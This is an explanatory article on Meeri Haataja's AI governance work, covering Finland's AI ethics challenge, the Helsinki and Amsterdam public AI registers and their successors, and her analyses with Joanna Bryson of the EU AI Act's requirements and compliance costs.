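# Meeri Haataja on AI registers, the EU AI Act and governing AI inside organisations

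## Who Meeri Haataja is and how Finland's AI ethics challenge worked

Meeri Haataja is a Finnish specialist in AI governance and the co-founder and chief executive of Saidot, a company whose software helps organisations document their AI systems. Few organisations that say AI should be fair and transparent have decided which employee must document what to achieve this, and most codes of AI ethics leave the question open. Since 2018 Haataja has tried to turn such principles into documents and routines, first through a national campaign in Finland and later through Saidot, whose software ran the public AI registers of Helsinki and Amsterdam.

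Two terms recur throughout her writing. Algorithmic transparency means disclosing that an automated system is in use, what it is for, how it works and who is responsible for it. AI governance is broader and covers the rules, roles and checks an organisation uses to decide which AI systems to build or buy and to keep them under control afterwards. An organisation can govern its AI well without telling the public anything, but it is harder to be transparent without good governance, because an authority that keeps no reliable records has little worth publishing.

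### Career

Haataja earned a master's degree at the Helsinki School of Economics and started out as a data scientist in telecommunications, according to her profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society. She then worked on data strategies and large AI projects at Accenture's analytics consultancy. At OP Financial Group, the largest financial services company in Finland, she led AI strategy and the implementation of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

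The second job probably shaped her later work more than the first. The GDPR gives people the right to learn what data a company has collected about them and to have it corrected or deleted, and a company can honour those rights only if it knows what data it holds. In *Finnish specialist helps make artificial intelligence human-centric*, a January 2019 Finland.fi interview, Haataja recalled wondering at OP how to convince the group's "owner-customers" that the data it collected about them was always truly for their benefit. She called the GDPR a foundation for shared ethical practices.

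Haataja co-founded Saidot in 2018 and became an affiliate of the Berkman Klein Center in 2019. She planned to work there during the 2021–2022 academic year on putting AI transparency into practice and connecting AI ethics with corporate social responsibility.

### The ethics challenge, step by step

Finland's economic affairs minister, Mika Lintilä, launched a national AI programme in May 2017 to make the country a leader in applying AI. Its first eight "key actions" covered areas such as competitiveness, data, skills and public services. It took up ethics later, along with security and the future of work. Haataja chaired the ethics working group, whose nine other members came from universities, a city and companies such as the forestry firm Stora Enso and the healthcare provider Terveystalo. The programme submitted its final report in March 2019.

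The programme's steering group complained in *Leading the way into the age of artificial intelligence* (Ministry of Economic Affairs and Employment, 2019, English edition) that the international debate set ethics against innovation. Haataja's group wanted to end that confrontation and get every company that develops or uses AI in Finland to commit to accountability. Because it could not compel companies to do so, it invited them to.

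The challenge opened in October 2018. Organisations that joined undertook to write ethical principles for their own use of AI. The working group published materials to help them begin, but each organisation drafted its own principles rather than signing a common text. By 11 March 2019 the list had 67 participants, including Microsoft Finland, the engineering company Wärtsilä, the national tax administration, the social insurance institution Kela, and many consultancies and start-ups. Saidot and Haataja's former employer OP had also joined, as had the employers of several members of the working group. The Berkman Klein Center gives the eventual total as more than 70 and describes the pledge as a commitment "to the ethical use of AI" and to defining principles, though an outsider can check only whether the principles were defined.

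The participants' statements varied a good deal in how far they went. The software company Digia published four principles in March 2019: openness and responsibility, transparency, assessability of impacts, and respect for privacy. Under the first, Digia promised to work with its customers to describe an algorithm's aim, what material it collects and why. Under the second, it offered to help customers trace the grounds for a decision, and said people should understand when an AI system decides and when it only recommends. These aims are sensible, but Digia did not specify a document, deadline or job title for any of them.

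Two other participants went further. In October 2018 the IT company Tieto (2018) announced ethics guidelines, along with a certification for its employees and new posts for "AI ethics and transparency engineers". Mustakallio's *Introducing the Futurice Principles for Ethical AI* explains that project teams at the consultancy Futurice had been asking for concrete tools, so the firm added a Data Ethics Canvas, a worksheet that teams use at the start of a project to identify and discuss ethical concerns.

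### What followed from the pledges

A little over three months after the launch, the programme asked participants what had changed. Every company that replied said it had started to create principles, and many planned to apply them abroad as well. The steering group concluded from this that the challenge had an international impact.

That is thin evidence, because the steering group did not give the number of replies and a company that had done nothing had little reason to answer. The companies had also signed up to start writing principles, so the survey measured whether they had begun to do what they promised and could not show any effect on an AI system. The claim about international impact is based on plans.

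The programme's account of the challenge also included no deadline, audit or penalty for participants that wrote no principles or ignored the ones they wrote. The steering group recommended keeping the participants together as a network for sharing good practice, and it wanted industry associations to take more responsibility for promoting and supervising self-regulation.

*Transparency and Explainability of AI Systems* (Balasubramaniam, Kauppinen and colleagues, 2022), a study from Aalto University, is the closest thing to an outside evaluation of the challenge. The researchers started from the challenge and looked for organisations in Finland that had published AI guidelines. They found sixteen: nine professional services and software firms, five consumer businesses and two public bodies. The researchers do not say whether all sixteen had joined the challenge, but even if they had, they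 would make up less than a quarter of the participants. Other participants may have kept their principles internal.

Fourteen of the sixteen had a guideline on transparency, and thirteen of those included explainability, meaning that people affected by a system can get an understandable account of it. Only eight had a guideline on accountability. The researchers sorted the texts by four questions: to whom the organisation will explain, what it will explain, in which situations, and who does the explaining. The guidelines had plenty on what to explain, such as a system's purpose, data, outputs and limitations. Only two of the sixteen addressed who would do the explaining. One proposed AI that generates its own explanations and the other proposed software tools. No organisation gave the job to a person, although several promised that each system would have an owner whom people could contact.

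Balasubramaniam and colleagues warn that guidelines "do not necessarily reflect what is happening in these organizations". A 2023 extension of the study, *Transparency and explainability of AI systems*, added work with practitioners on how to define explainability requirements, but did not examine whether the participants kept their commitments. No published study appears to have measured whether the challenge changed practice. Some participants still maintain principles. The Finnish Tax Administration's *The Tax Administration’s principles for responsible use of AI* cover development, use and oversight, and Technology Industries of Finland, an industry association, revised its *AI principles* page in April 2026. It is unclear whether they would have done so without the challenge.

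In October 2018 IEEE, the engineers' association that also develops technical standards, launched a stricter scheme, the Ethics Certification Program for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems (ECPAIS), with Haataja as chair. It aimed to define marks that organisations could seek for a product, system or service, a little like the safety mark on an electrical appliance. The programme began with transparency, accountability and the reduction of algorithmic bias, meaning systematic errors that disadvantage some groups. Founding members included Saidot, Accenture, the cities of Vienna and Espoo, and Finland's Ministry of Finance.

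In February 2020 IEEE announced that its experts had finished criteria for all three subjects, and invited organisations to try them in particular industries. IEEE now offers certification of this kind under the name CertifAIEd. In certification, other people set the test and decide whether the applicant has passed, whereas participants in the Finnish challenge did both themselves.

### Why an organisation would pay for this

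Documenting every AI system and submitting it to a check takes much more work than writing principles, so organisations need a reason to do it. In an October 2019 essay, as summarised in the Berkman Klein Center's *Why Do Companies and Cities Invest in AI Ethics and Governance* (2019), Haataja said they act for reasons of finance, reputation, legal compliance and contract. She argued that AI had become more influential and its problems more visible, and that organisations were sharing more data with one another. In that situation, "companies ask for standards and regulation to bring some much-needed clarity and predictability".

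Contracts are the least obvious of the four motives. A bank that buys a credit-scoring system takes on the consequences of the vendor's mistakes, so it has reason to demand evidence about the system before it signs. The vendor has reason to demand the same from whoever supplied the data. Such demands can pass down a supply chain without any regulator. The Finnish steering group made a related argument about the whole economy, saying that uncertainty about how law and ethics apply was slowing the use of AI and that clear rules would encourage it.

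Haataja had a commercial interest in this argument, since Saidot sells to the organisations she was describing. The link between good conduct and profit is also less certain than the argument needs. Vaiste, who had sat on her working group, likewise assumed in *Ethics of AI Technologies and Organizational Roles* (2019) that responsible business is profitable, but conceded that the point is "partly debatable" despite strong evidence for it.

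The four motives also lead companies to do different things. A company worried about its reputation may need only a well-written web page. A customer or a regulator can ask to see the records behind the page, so contracts and law give a company a reason to keep them. In 2019 the legal motive was still weak for AI, because the GDPR governs personal data and the EU had no general law on AI systems. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has since set duties for AI systems according to their risk. It places stricter requirements on high-risk systems and bans certain harmful uses, as Tech Policy Press' *Responsible AI as a Business Necessity* outlines.

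### From a principle to a procedure

The principle "be transparent" states an aim but leaves each organisation to decide how to meet it. The review *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) found transparency in 73 of 84 ethics documents from around the world, more often than any other principle, but the documents differed greatly on what an organisation should disclose. Some listed source code, while others listed the system's limitations, the name of whoever is responsible, or the sums invested in AI. Two companies could adopt the principle in good faith, and one might publish its code while the other only stated on its website that it uses AI.

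Researchers in the field repeatedly complained in these years that guidelines tell developers "what" to do but not "how", as *Time for AI (Ethics) Maturity Model Is Now* (2021) put it. In *Putting AI Ethics into Practice*, Mäntymäki, Minkkinen and colleagues (2022) still judged that the organisational processes for responsible AI were only beginning to take shape.

In spring 2018, before the challenge began, Vaiste interviewed ten experts at Finnish IT companies and asked which role on a project carries the greatest responsibility for ethical risks. They all said that everyone shares it, though Vaiste allowed that the wording of the question may have invited this answer. Still, sharing the responsibility among everyone doesn't give any particular person a specific task.

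A procedure sets out who must record what, when, and for whom. In the 2019 interview, Haataja gave the example of an employer using an AI system that judges job applicants partly by analysing tiny movements of the face, and asked whether this might lead to discrimination. An employer with only a principle would declare that it recruits fairly and openly. If it also had a procedure, the recruitment manager would have to complete a record before the system went live, stating the system's purpose, the data it uses and the results of tests for bias. A named colleague would review the record and could refuse approval. Applicants would receive a short version in plain language, and the manager would update the record whenever the vendor changed the system. This would not guarantee a fair system, but if an applicant complained, there would be a document to examine and a person to ask.

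Haataja presented her own version for the public sector in September 2019, in slides for a seminar on occupational health care. In *Tekoälyn käyttö ja eettinen pohdinta suomalaisessa yhteiskunnassa* (roughly, "The use of AI and ethical reflection in Finnish society"; Haataja, 2019), she gave transparency priority over the other principles: "Without transparency we have no means to monitor any other ethics principles". For example, outsiders can't test an authority's claim that its system treats people equally unless they know that the system exists, what data it takes in and what tests it has been through.

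Her draft sorted the information by audience. Citizens would get a simple account without having to ask, and more detail on request. Staff operating the system would get their own information, and independent auditors would see everything. The draft listed twelve headings for disclosure, including the system's purpose, owner, input data, bias test results and the role of the human operator. The documentation was to follow the system until its retirement. The draft specified what to disclose, when and to whom far more fully than the published guidelines did, but it left open who inside the authority would fill in the twelve headings, and with what time and budget.

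Haataja expected that disclosure would need someone to act on it, and in the same slides she called for an independent body to oversee algorithms in the Finnish public sector. She also announced a project by six organisations, including Kela, the Ministry of Justice, the cities of Espoo and Helsinki, and Saidot, to define what citizens have a right to know about public-sector AI and how authorities should tell them. Helsinki opened its register a year later.

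## How the Helsinki and Amsterdam AI registers work, and what registers have achieved

On 28 September 2020, Helsinki and Amsterdam became the first cities to open AI registers. An AI register is a public, searchable list of the AI systems an authority uses, with a standard description of each. Saidot supplied the software. Haataja, Linda van de Fliert and Pasi Rautio wrote the white paper that set out the idea, *Public AI Registers*, as Amsterdam Smart City announced at the time.

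The paper rests on the argument that people in a democracy should still be able to see what officials do in their name, and object to it, when officials pass part of the work to an algorithm. In the summary that the City of Amsterdam publishes, the three authors conclude that every citizen should have access to understandable, current information about how algorithms affect their life and about the grounds for algorithmic decisions.

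"Public AI Registers" defines a register as a "standardised, searchable and archivable way" to document the decisions and assumptions made in developing, introducing, managing and finally dismantling an algorithm. If every entry covers the same questions, readers can compare systems and notice when an authority has skipped a question. Search helps residents who don't know which department runs a system. The archive matters most after a system is no longer in use, because someone who was treated wrongly may complain years later.

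The white paper has eight headings for disclosure, compared with twelve in Haataja's 2019 draft. They cover the system's purpose and impacts, who is accountable for it, which datasets it uses, how it processes them, non-discrimination, human oversight, the risks and what the authority does about them, and explainability. The paper proposes that authorities document all their algorithmic systems this way, with help from their technology suppliers, as a standard procedure in every government AI project.

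### One entry, field by field

One of Amsterdam's first three entries described an algorithm for handling reports of illegal holiday rentals. Residents may let their homes to tourists for at most 30 nights a year, to no more than four people at a time, and must notify the city. Neighbours and rental platforms report suspected violations, and the city has limited staff to follow them up.

The table uses a later version of the city's text, published in the national Algorithm Register as *Enforcing illegal holiday rentals*. It sorts the text under the white paper's eight fields, although the national register uses a somewhat different form.

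| White paper's field | What a resident can read |
|---|---|
| Purpose and impacts | The algorithm estimates the risk that a reported home is illegally let, so that staff can investigate the likeliest cases first. A report may move up or down the queue. |
| Accountability | A general municipal email address, with no named official. |
| Datasets | Five years of past cases, plus population and building records, item by item. |
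| Data processing | A "random forest", which averages the estimates of many decision trees. It runs only when a new report comes in. |
| Non-discrimination | No results of any test for bias. |
| Human oversight | Staff investigate on paper and on site, then discuss the file before anyone decides. Someone monitors the algorithm. |
| Risks and mitigation | Staff may trust the algorithm too much, so they get work instructions and a workshop. The city evaluates reliability in a pilot. |
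| Explainability | For each case, a method called SHAP calculates which factors raised or lowered the estimate, and staff see the result. |

Amsterdam built this algorithm itself, so its staff could describe it without having to get information from a vendor. An entry still takes a lot of work. *AI Registers for Public Organizations* (Nieuwenhuizen and van Vliet, 2023), a presentation of research at Utrecht University, divides the process into six steps. An organisation first finds out what algorithms it has, which is harder for a large one, and classifies them by risk. It then collects the documentation internally and reviews it for publication. During the review, staff rewrite the text for lay readers and consider whether any detail would help people game the system. Finally, the organisation publishes the entry and should keep it up to date until the algorithm is retired.

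An owner whose flat has been inspected can learn from the Amsterdam entry that the visit followed a report, that software influenced how soon the inspectors arrived, and that people decided whether she had broken the rules. She can email the city to ask which factors raised her estimate. But the city gives no error rate, so she can't tell how often a high estimate leads to inspectors visiting people who did nothing wrong. The data include the occupants' names, which can hint at ethnic origin, and she can't find out whether the city checked for that. The entry also has no instructions for appealing. Its status is "Out of use", with no date or reason given.

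### Floridi against Cath and Jansen

Both cities defined AI broadly. Amsterdam included any software that predicts, decides or advises using data analysis, statistics or self-learning, according to *Transparency for Smart Cities*, a report on the launch in the newsletter The Batch. Helsinki covered machine learning and also simpler programs that residents might consider AI even if experts would not. A broad definition makes sense because a crude scoring rule can harm someone as much as a sophisticated model can.

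But a broad definition achieves little if agencies don't have to list anything, and Haataja told The Batch that they were taking part "voluntarily for building and retaining trust with their citizens". Helsinki opened with five entries and Amsterdam with three. DataEthics' *Building Trustworthy AI in Cities With Public AI Registers* reported more than thirty AI projects under way in the two cities, and Cities Today reported that both planned to add more applications in the coming months.

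In *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*, an editorial published within a month of the launch, the philosopher Luciano Floridi thought the small number mattered less than the approach. After years of new codes and manifestos, he liked that the cities treated AI as an ordinary utility under the rules that already govern city services. He thought other cities could join and share what they learned about which systems work. He also argued that a register can improve conduct even if nobody reads it, because officials know that someone might. But he thought openness might not be enough to build trust, and wanted feedback with "real teeth" and a role for residents in designing services from the planning stage.

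Cath and Jansen (2021) replied to him in *Dutch Comfort*. They had done fieldwork on government technology in the Netherlands, and they found the eight entries "largely uncontentious". The register included no systems from policing or welfare, where automated systems had done the most damage, and Cath and Jansen thought such systems were unlikely ever to appear. Amsterdam listed its own parking-control cars but not the commercial scanning vehicles on the same streets. It listed a crowd-monitoring camera experiment but not the police's facial recognition trials in the same places. In 2021 the city also removed two entries, including the crowd monitor, from the register's home page, and Cath and Jansen could find no explanation.

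Cath and Jansen's deeper objection was that by showing a few harmless systems, a city presents AI as normal and skips the question of whether it should use AI at all. They called this "ethics theater", after security measures that reassure people without protecting them. Floridi had suggested that familiarity would calm fears of the Terminator. Cath and Jansen answered that Dutch people had better reasons to worry. A court had ruled against the government's welfare-fraud detection system, and the cabinet had fallen in 2021 after the tax office, relying on automated systems, wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud.

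Both sides think registers make AI look ordinary, but they disagree about whether that is good. Helsinki's introduction to its register gives Cath and Jansen some support. In *Get to know AI Register*, the City of Helsinki tells residents that "AI has become an inseparable part of our daily lives", which treats the use of AI as settled before any discussion of whether the city needs it.

The white paper predates the critique but contains a decent answer to it. Haataja and her co-authors proposed entries for all of an authority's systems, starting in development. A city that followed the proposal would have to list its welfare algorithms early enough for residents to oppose them. People who want to ban a system also need to know that it exists. On this view, the eight entries were a poor implementation of a sound idea. The proposal's weakness is that it was voluntary, so the authorities with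 the most to hide could decline. Also, none of the eight fields requires the authority to explain why it needs an algorithm at all.

### What Amsterdam listed later

Amsterdam merged its register into the national one on 1 January 2025, partly to save management costs, according to Digital Government's *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026). The city had 69 descriptions there on 5 June 2026, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations develops the national register itself as open-source software, according to a copy of its *About the Algorithm Register*, so Amsterdam's entries no longer depend on Saidot. Helsinki still has a separate site, *Artificial intelligence systems of Helsinki*, which includes an entry for a retired outdoor-activities chatbot, marked as no longer in use. It is unclear whether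 Saidot still supplies the software for Helsinki's site.

Cath and Jansen's prediction about sensitive systems was wrong, at least for those the city runs. The Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* page lists a face-comparison system for registering people, a tool that helps decide whether a place needs camera surveillance, and dashboards on area bans and demonstrations. It also lists several systems for benefits. The city grants about 5% of applications for one benefit for the self-employed without any employee taking part, according to the Algorithm Register.

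The most sensitive entry is probably Smart Check, a model that labelled applications for welfare benefits as worth investigating or not. The city explains in the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry that it trained the model on past cases, using fifteen data points, and ran a pilot from April to July 2023. One enforcement employee checked each label, a second investigated the application if needed, and a third person made the decision. Cath and Jansen complained that systems of this kind were missing from the registers, but residents can read about this one in detail.

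The register entry still presents the city's case for starting the pilot. Under "Considerations", the city lists three advantages and no drawbacks. It reports that the model treated groups more equally than current practice on "almost all" sensitive characteristics, but leaves out the figures and the exceptions. The entry has the status "Out of use" and an end date of September 2023. The city last edited it two years later, but left in a promise to decide after the pilot whether the new method is better for residents. The entry contains no account of how the pilot went or why the city stopped it.

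In a version of Amsterdam's list last edited in September 2025, the city classed 32 of 61 algorithms as "impactful" and left the impact assessment field empty for eleven of them, including the face-comparison system. An empty field doesn't prove that nobody made an assessment, since the holiday-rental entry leaves the field empty but links to an assessment document further down.

An Amsterdam official told Digital Government that the city's internal quality procedure always begins with the question of whether the city should want the system at all. If that is accurate, officials do discuss whether an algorithm is needed, as Cath and Jansen wanted, but they do so internally. Neither the holiday-rental entry nor the Smart Check entry contains any record of such a discussion.

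### From two cities to national registers

The Dutch national register, the Algoritmeregister, opened in December 2022 with 109 algorithms from 14 organisations, according to its documentation. By 5 June 2026 it had 1,450 descriptions and 513 affiliated organisations. The number of descriptions varied widely between organisations. Utrecht had published 45 and The Hague 43, while Eindhoven had published six and Maastricht had joined without publishing any.

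Parliament wanted publication to be compulsory. Centric, a software vendor, wrote in 2023 that it was not yet compulsory and would become so in 2025 at the earliest. In April 2026 the ministry still described the organisations as "participating" and set itself a target of 1,600 descriptions for the year, which suggests it was relying mainly on persuasion.

Efforts to persuade authorities to register their algorithms had worked slowly. Open State (2024), a Dutch group that campaigns for open government, calculated that after two years authorities had published only 2% of their estimated high-impact algorithms. The ministries together accounted for 4% of the entries in the register. The register has grown since, and the 2% figure is uncertain because nobody knows exactly how many such algorithms exist. But even if the estimated total was several times too high, the register was still far from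 complete at the time.

Canada's federal government published its first register in November 2025, with 409 systems from 42 institutions. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law scholar Teresa Scassa notes that it was a starting point for a consultation that ran until 31 March 2026, and that the final version may differ. Most of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies do not appear in the first register.

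A legal duty would help, but Canada's experience with an older rule is discouraging. Since 2019 a federal directive has required agencies that automate decisions to complete an impact assessment, and they are supposed to publish the results. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 303 automated tools, of which only 4% had a publicly available assessment.

### What registers leave out, and who reads them

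Das and colleagues also made the most thorough study of a single register. They tallied the structured fields in all 409 Canadian entries and coded the descriptions by hand, using a framework that covers the algorithm, the surrounding bureaucracy and staff discretion. When the descriptions repeatedly omitted a subject, they treated the omission as a finding. Because they studied the descriptions and not the systems, their method cannot show how any system performs. It also depends on judgement, since one researcher did the initial coding and the team settled disagreements by discussion. They did not calculate how often independent coders would agree.

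About 86% of the systems were for government employees, mostly to save time. A quarter of the entries did not specify the data. The departments wrote far more about technical capabilities than about how staff learn to use a system, how often it fails, or what an official should do when it is wrong. The border agency's Fuzzy Search, which flags high-risk travellers and goods, draws on 28 collections of personal data, more than any other system listed. The public learns almost nothing about how officers review the flags. Chinook, a widely criticised tool used in processing visas, is not listed under that name.

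Das and colleagues conclude that registers shape what people regard as accountable, and that these omissions are likely to recur in other countries. Some of the omissions probably have a simpler cause, which is that the registers have no field for the missing information. The fields they describe cover matters such as a system's users, developer, data and results, but not human oversight, non-discrimination or risks, which are three of the white paper's eight. Departments rarely add information that a form doesn't request. Adding the missing fields would therefore help, although authorities may leave them blank, as Amsterdam has done with some existing fields.

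Nieuwenhuizen, at Utrecht, compared five registers and interviewed six managers responsible for registers, seven people at oversight authorities and seven at watchdog groups. The interviews showed that registers lacked regulation, oversight, a clear goal and a defined audience. One person mainly wanted to know which algorithms were running, to track risks, while another asked about upkeep and energy use. Some spoke of "deceptive transparency", and one described organisations that want a register but don't provide the means or commitment to maintain it, so it becomes a token gesture.

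The same research offers some support for Floridi's claim that the mere possibility of an audience improves conduct. It reports benefits including greater awareness, better decisions and a "disciplining effect" on civil servants. These are perceptions from 20 interviews. The presentation does not state how many people shared each one, or describe an algorithm that an authority changed because of a register. The benefits come largely from preparing an entry, so an organisation could get many of them from an unpublished internal list.

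Few Amsterdam residents seem to know about the city's register. In May 2023, more than two and a half years after it opened, the city surveyed 200 members of its research panel, and 99 answered. The City of Amsterdam's *Citizen participation in the use of algorithms by the municipality of Amsterdam* reports that 94% had never heard of the register. After reading an explanation, 39% said they would use it and 45% were unsure. The sample is small, but respondents were probably more interested in the subject than most people are, so awareness across the city may be even lower.

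In the survey, ninety per cent of respondents wanted to be able to contest a decision made with an algorithm, and one remarked that the register would be useful only to someone who already knew that an algorithm had played a part. Someone whose application is refused has no reason to search the register unless the decision letter mentions the algorithm and says where to read about it. Without such a notice, its readers are likely to be journalists, researchers and campaigners, and Cath and Jansen had pointed out that this group is small and short of money.

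### What the project influenced

The best evidence of influence comes from the Netherlands. Suzie Kewal, who heads AI and algorithm policy at the interior ministry, told Digital Government that Amsterdam's experience with its own register and its internal work on responsible algorithms "served as important inspiration" for the national one. The article misdates Amsterdam's launch to 2019, but Kewal is well placed to know where her ministry got its ideas. She credits the city, not the white paper or Saidot. The national register also had other causes. Parliament had asked for one, the benefits scandal had made the subject urgent, and Centric traces the register to a joint project of the four largest cities, the provinces, the police and the national infrastructure agency.

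Helsinki's experience has also informed a shared data schema, a common set of fields for describing algorithms, which nine cities developed so that places with less money can copy it. The law firm Burges Salmon's commentary on the schema, *Does your city use AI*, quotes Rautio on how hard it is to decide which systems belong in a register when a city employs almost 40,000 people.

Other links to the two cities' registers are weaker. Das and colleagues credit Amsterdam and Helsinki with inspiring calls for similar disclosure elsewhere, but the Canadian government presented its register partly as a way to reduce duplication between departments, whereas the white paper argued for registers on democratic grounds. Kela, the Finnish benefits agency, joined Saidot's transparency project in 2019 and published a register of its AI applications more than six years later, in February 2026 (Kela, 2026).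 The European Commission proposed an EU database of high-risk systems in April 2021, seven months after the two cities opened their registers, but the timing alone does not show that it took the idea from them.

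## What Haataja and Bryson argued about the EU AI Act, and what became law

Helsinki and Amsterdam could choose what to put in their registers, but the AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, would oblige companies and authorities to document many of their AI systems. Haataja wrote three papers about it with Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin. They supported the law and thought most organisations could comply at a reasonable cost. They objected to draft requirements that were impossible to meet or easy to avoid.

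### How the Act works

According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. It bans nine practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk systems are legal but must meet strict requirements. They include safety components of products such as surgical robots, and systems for purposes the Act lists, such as sorting CVs, scoring exams or deciding who gets a loan. The only duty for a chatbot is to tell people that they are dealing with AI. The great majority of systems face almost no new rules.

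For a high-risk system, the Act divides duties between the provider and the deployer. Suppose a software company sells a tool that ranks job applicants. As the provider, it must manage the tool's risks, check its training data, write technical documentation and make human oversight possible. It then carries out a conformity assessment to show that the tool meets these requirements. Most providers may do this themselves, but some need an outside body. If the company follows harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, the law presumes that it complies. After the sale, it must monitor the tool's performance. The employer who buys the tool is the deployer and must follow the instructions, have someone oversee the results, keep logs and report problems.

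### The 2022 paper: what to fix and what to keep

Haataja and Bryson (2022), in *Reflections on the EU's AI Act*, asked for eight changes. They called it "simply unacceptable" that member states could exempt public authorities from fines, since many of the banned and high-risk uses are in the public sector. The exemption would also be unfair to contractors, because a company that sold a welfare system to a city could be fined for its mistakes, while the city had little reason to supervise the system properly.

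They also objected to a requirement for data sets "free of bias", because even complete data reflect the biases of the world they describe. An impossible rule would invite lawsuits and ridicule, so they wanted providers to document proportionate efforts to reduce bias instead. They complained that the draft let companies decide whether to involve the people a system affects, so a vendor could develop a hiring tool without consulting any applicants. They suggested that affected communities might have more say in the Act's governance, for example when experts write the standards.

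Haataja and Bryson's most contested request was that the law define AI broadly enough to cover any software that does a high-risk job, whatever technique it uses. Otherwise, they argued, companies would have a reason to choose obscure methods over well-understood ones. Barczentewicz and Mueller (2021) had argued in *More Than Meets The AI* that a sweeping definition would impose significant costs on ordinary software. The disagreement is largely about how heavy the duties would be, since Haataja and Bryson expected most software to face few or none.

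That is also why they defended proportionality, the principle that duties should match the risk. They thought the Act's four risk levels were a good start but too coarse, and asked what should happen when a start-up's system grows from affecting 4 million people to 40 million without changing its purpose.

They also liked that the draft put responsibility on providers and deployers rather than on the people affected by AI. They cited a Commission survey in which 60% of organisations said they buy AI ready for use. Such buyers depend on the vendor for information, and the draft required vendors to supply "instructions for use" covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, oversight measures and expected lifetime. Haataja and Bryson predicted that these instructions would soon become part of contracts, which fits Haataja's earlier view that buyers can demand evidence without waiting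 for a regulator.

Haataja and Bryson called the EU database a "well-hidden, golden secret" of the proposal. Providers would have to register every high-risk system whose purpose was listed in the proposal, and anyone could search the entries. Filing would cost little, since the provider has already written the documents. Exposure to competitors, journalists and activists would be a greater burden. Haataja and Bryson also wanted providers to be able to register all other AI systems voluntarily. A compulsory database fixes the main weakness of the city registers, but their hope that citizens would use it for democratic oversight looks optimistic, given how few members of Amsterdam's research panel had heard of the city's register.

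### What compliance would cost

Haataja and Bryson took their cost figures from the Commission's impact assessment, which uses a typical AI project costing €170,000.

| Cost | Amount | Share of €170,000 | Share stated in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider meets the requirements | €6,000–7,000 | 3.5–4.1% | about 4–5% |
| Outside body verifies the system, if needed | €3,000–7,500 | 1.8–4.4% | 2–5% |
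| Deployer oversees the system, per year | €5,000–8,000 | 2.9–4.7% | none |

The stated percentages are slightly too high, but the error doesn't affect the argument. A provider that needs outside verification would pay €9,000 to €14,500 in total, or 5.3% to 8.5% of the project's cost. Human oversight costs more in the long run because each deployer pays for it every year, which would come to €25,000 to €40,000 over five years. Haataja and Bryson judged most of the estimates reasonable and in line with their experience, though they offered no measurements of their own. They warned that costs could become disproportionate if the EU required outside verification for many more systems.

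Others estimated far higher costs. In July 2021, Mueller estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and cut AI investment by almost 20%. He also estimated that one high-risk product would cost a small business up to €400,000. Mueller worked at the Center for Data Innovation, which Haataja and Bryson described as a "high-profile US lobbyist" in *What costs should we expect from the EU's AI Act?*

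Mueller had drawn on a study for the Commission by the Brussels think tank CEPS and two partners. CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) that he had probably multiplied a 17% compliance cost by all forecast AI investment. The main requirements apply only to high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed to be 10% of all AI systems. Correcting for this alone would reduce €31 billion to about €3.1 billion, if high-risk systems attract a proportionate share of investment. The 17% also applies only to companies that don't already do any of the required work. Most companies already test their products for accuracy, for example, so they would pay less.

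Even so, 17% of a €170,000 project is €28,900, more than four times the Commission's figure for meeting the requirements. This may be partly because the Commission left out some cost categories that the study had included. Haataja and Bryson pointed this out in their 2021 paper, and said Mueller had missed it by treating the two documents as one.

Mueller's figure of €400,000 for a small firm is a plausible worst case, unlike the €31 billion, which rests on a mistake. A provider of high-risk systems needs a quality management system, which is a set of procedures for controlling how it designs, tests and monitors its products. CEPS estimated that setting one up from scratch costs €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it costs €71,400 a year. The higher setup estimate plus a year's maintenance comes to €401,400, which is probably where the €400,000 came from. CEPS replied that a company bears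 the full cost only if it has no such system yet, and that the cost falls for later products, but a start-up with one product and no system would still bear the full cost. Even the lowest setup estimate is more than the entire €170,000 project, and the verification costs that Haataja and Bryson quoted are for a provider that already has an audited quality management system.

The Commission also argued that companies already do much of the required work. Mueller told Tech Monitor that, if so, "surely that undermines the need for the law in the first place". A Commission spokesperson answered that safety and fundamental rights can't depend on companies' goodwill. Each argument holds for some of the duties. A vendor has a commercial reason to check that its hiring tool is accurate, but much less reason to document how the tool treats the people it rejects. Existing practice is therefore likely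 to save companies the least on duties that protect people outside the company.

All these figures are forecasts from 2020 and 2021, and CEPS conceded that the true costs could be higher or lower. The high-risk requirements don't apply yet, so nobody can observe the full cost of complying with them. More recent evidence is about obstacles rather than monetary costs. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Simplifying European AI Regulation*, based on 15 interviews and a workshop, reports significant hurdles in putting the Act into practice. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lawmakers acknowledged that late standards and slow preparation by member states had made the burden "heavier than expected", but they gave no figure.

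### The 2023 paper: objections to Parliament's version

In May 2023 two committees of the European Parliament adopted their amendments to the AI Act. Haataja and Bryson (2023), in *The European Parliament's AI Regulation*, suspected that Parliament had set its demands high to leave room for bargaining with the member states. The change to the definition of a high-risk system worried them most. Under the earlier draft, a tool for ranking job applicants was high-risk because hiring was on the list of high-risk uses. Parliament added a condition that the tool must also pose a "significant risk of harm", and let the provider judge this first. A provider that saw no such risk could send the authority a one-page letter and put the tool on the market. The authority would have three months to object.

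Haataja and Bryson opposed this for three reasons. The list was already based on evidence of harm, so a second test cast doubt on the lawmakers' own work. The test also gave providers who didn't want to comply plenty of room to interpret the risk in their favour. And authorities would need many more staff to read the letters.

Haataja and Bryson trusted providers to assess their own conformity but not to classify their own systems. The two differ because a company that assesses itself must still write the full documentation, which an authority can check later, while one that exempts itself never has to write most of it. There is still a reasonable case for some exemption. A tool that only converts CVs to a common format is used in hiring but is unlikely to harm anyone, and giving it the full set of duties would conflict with the proportionality they had defended.

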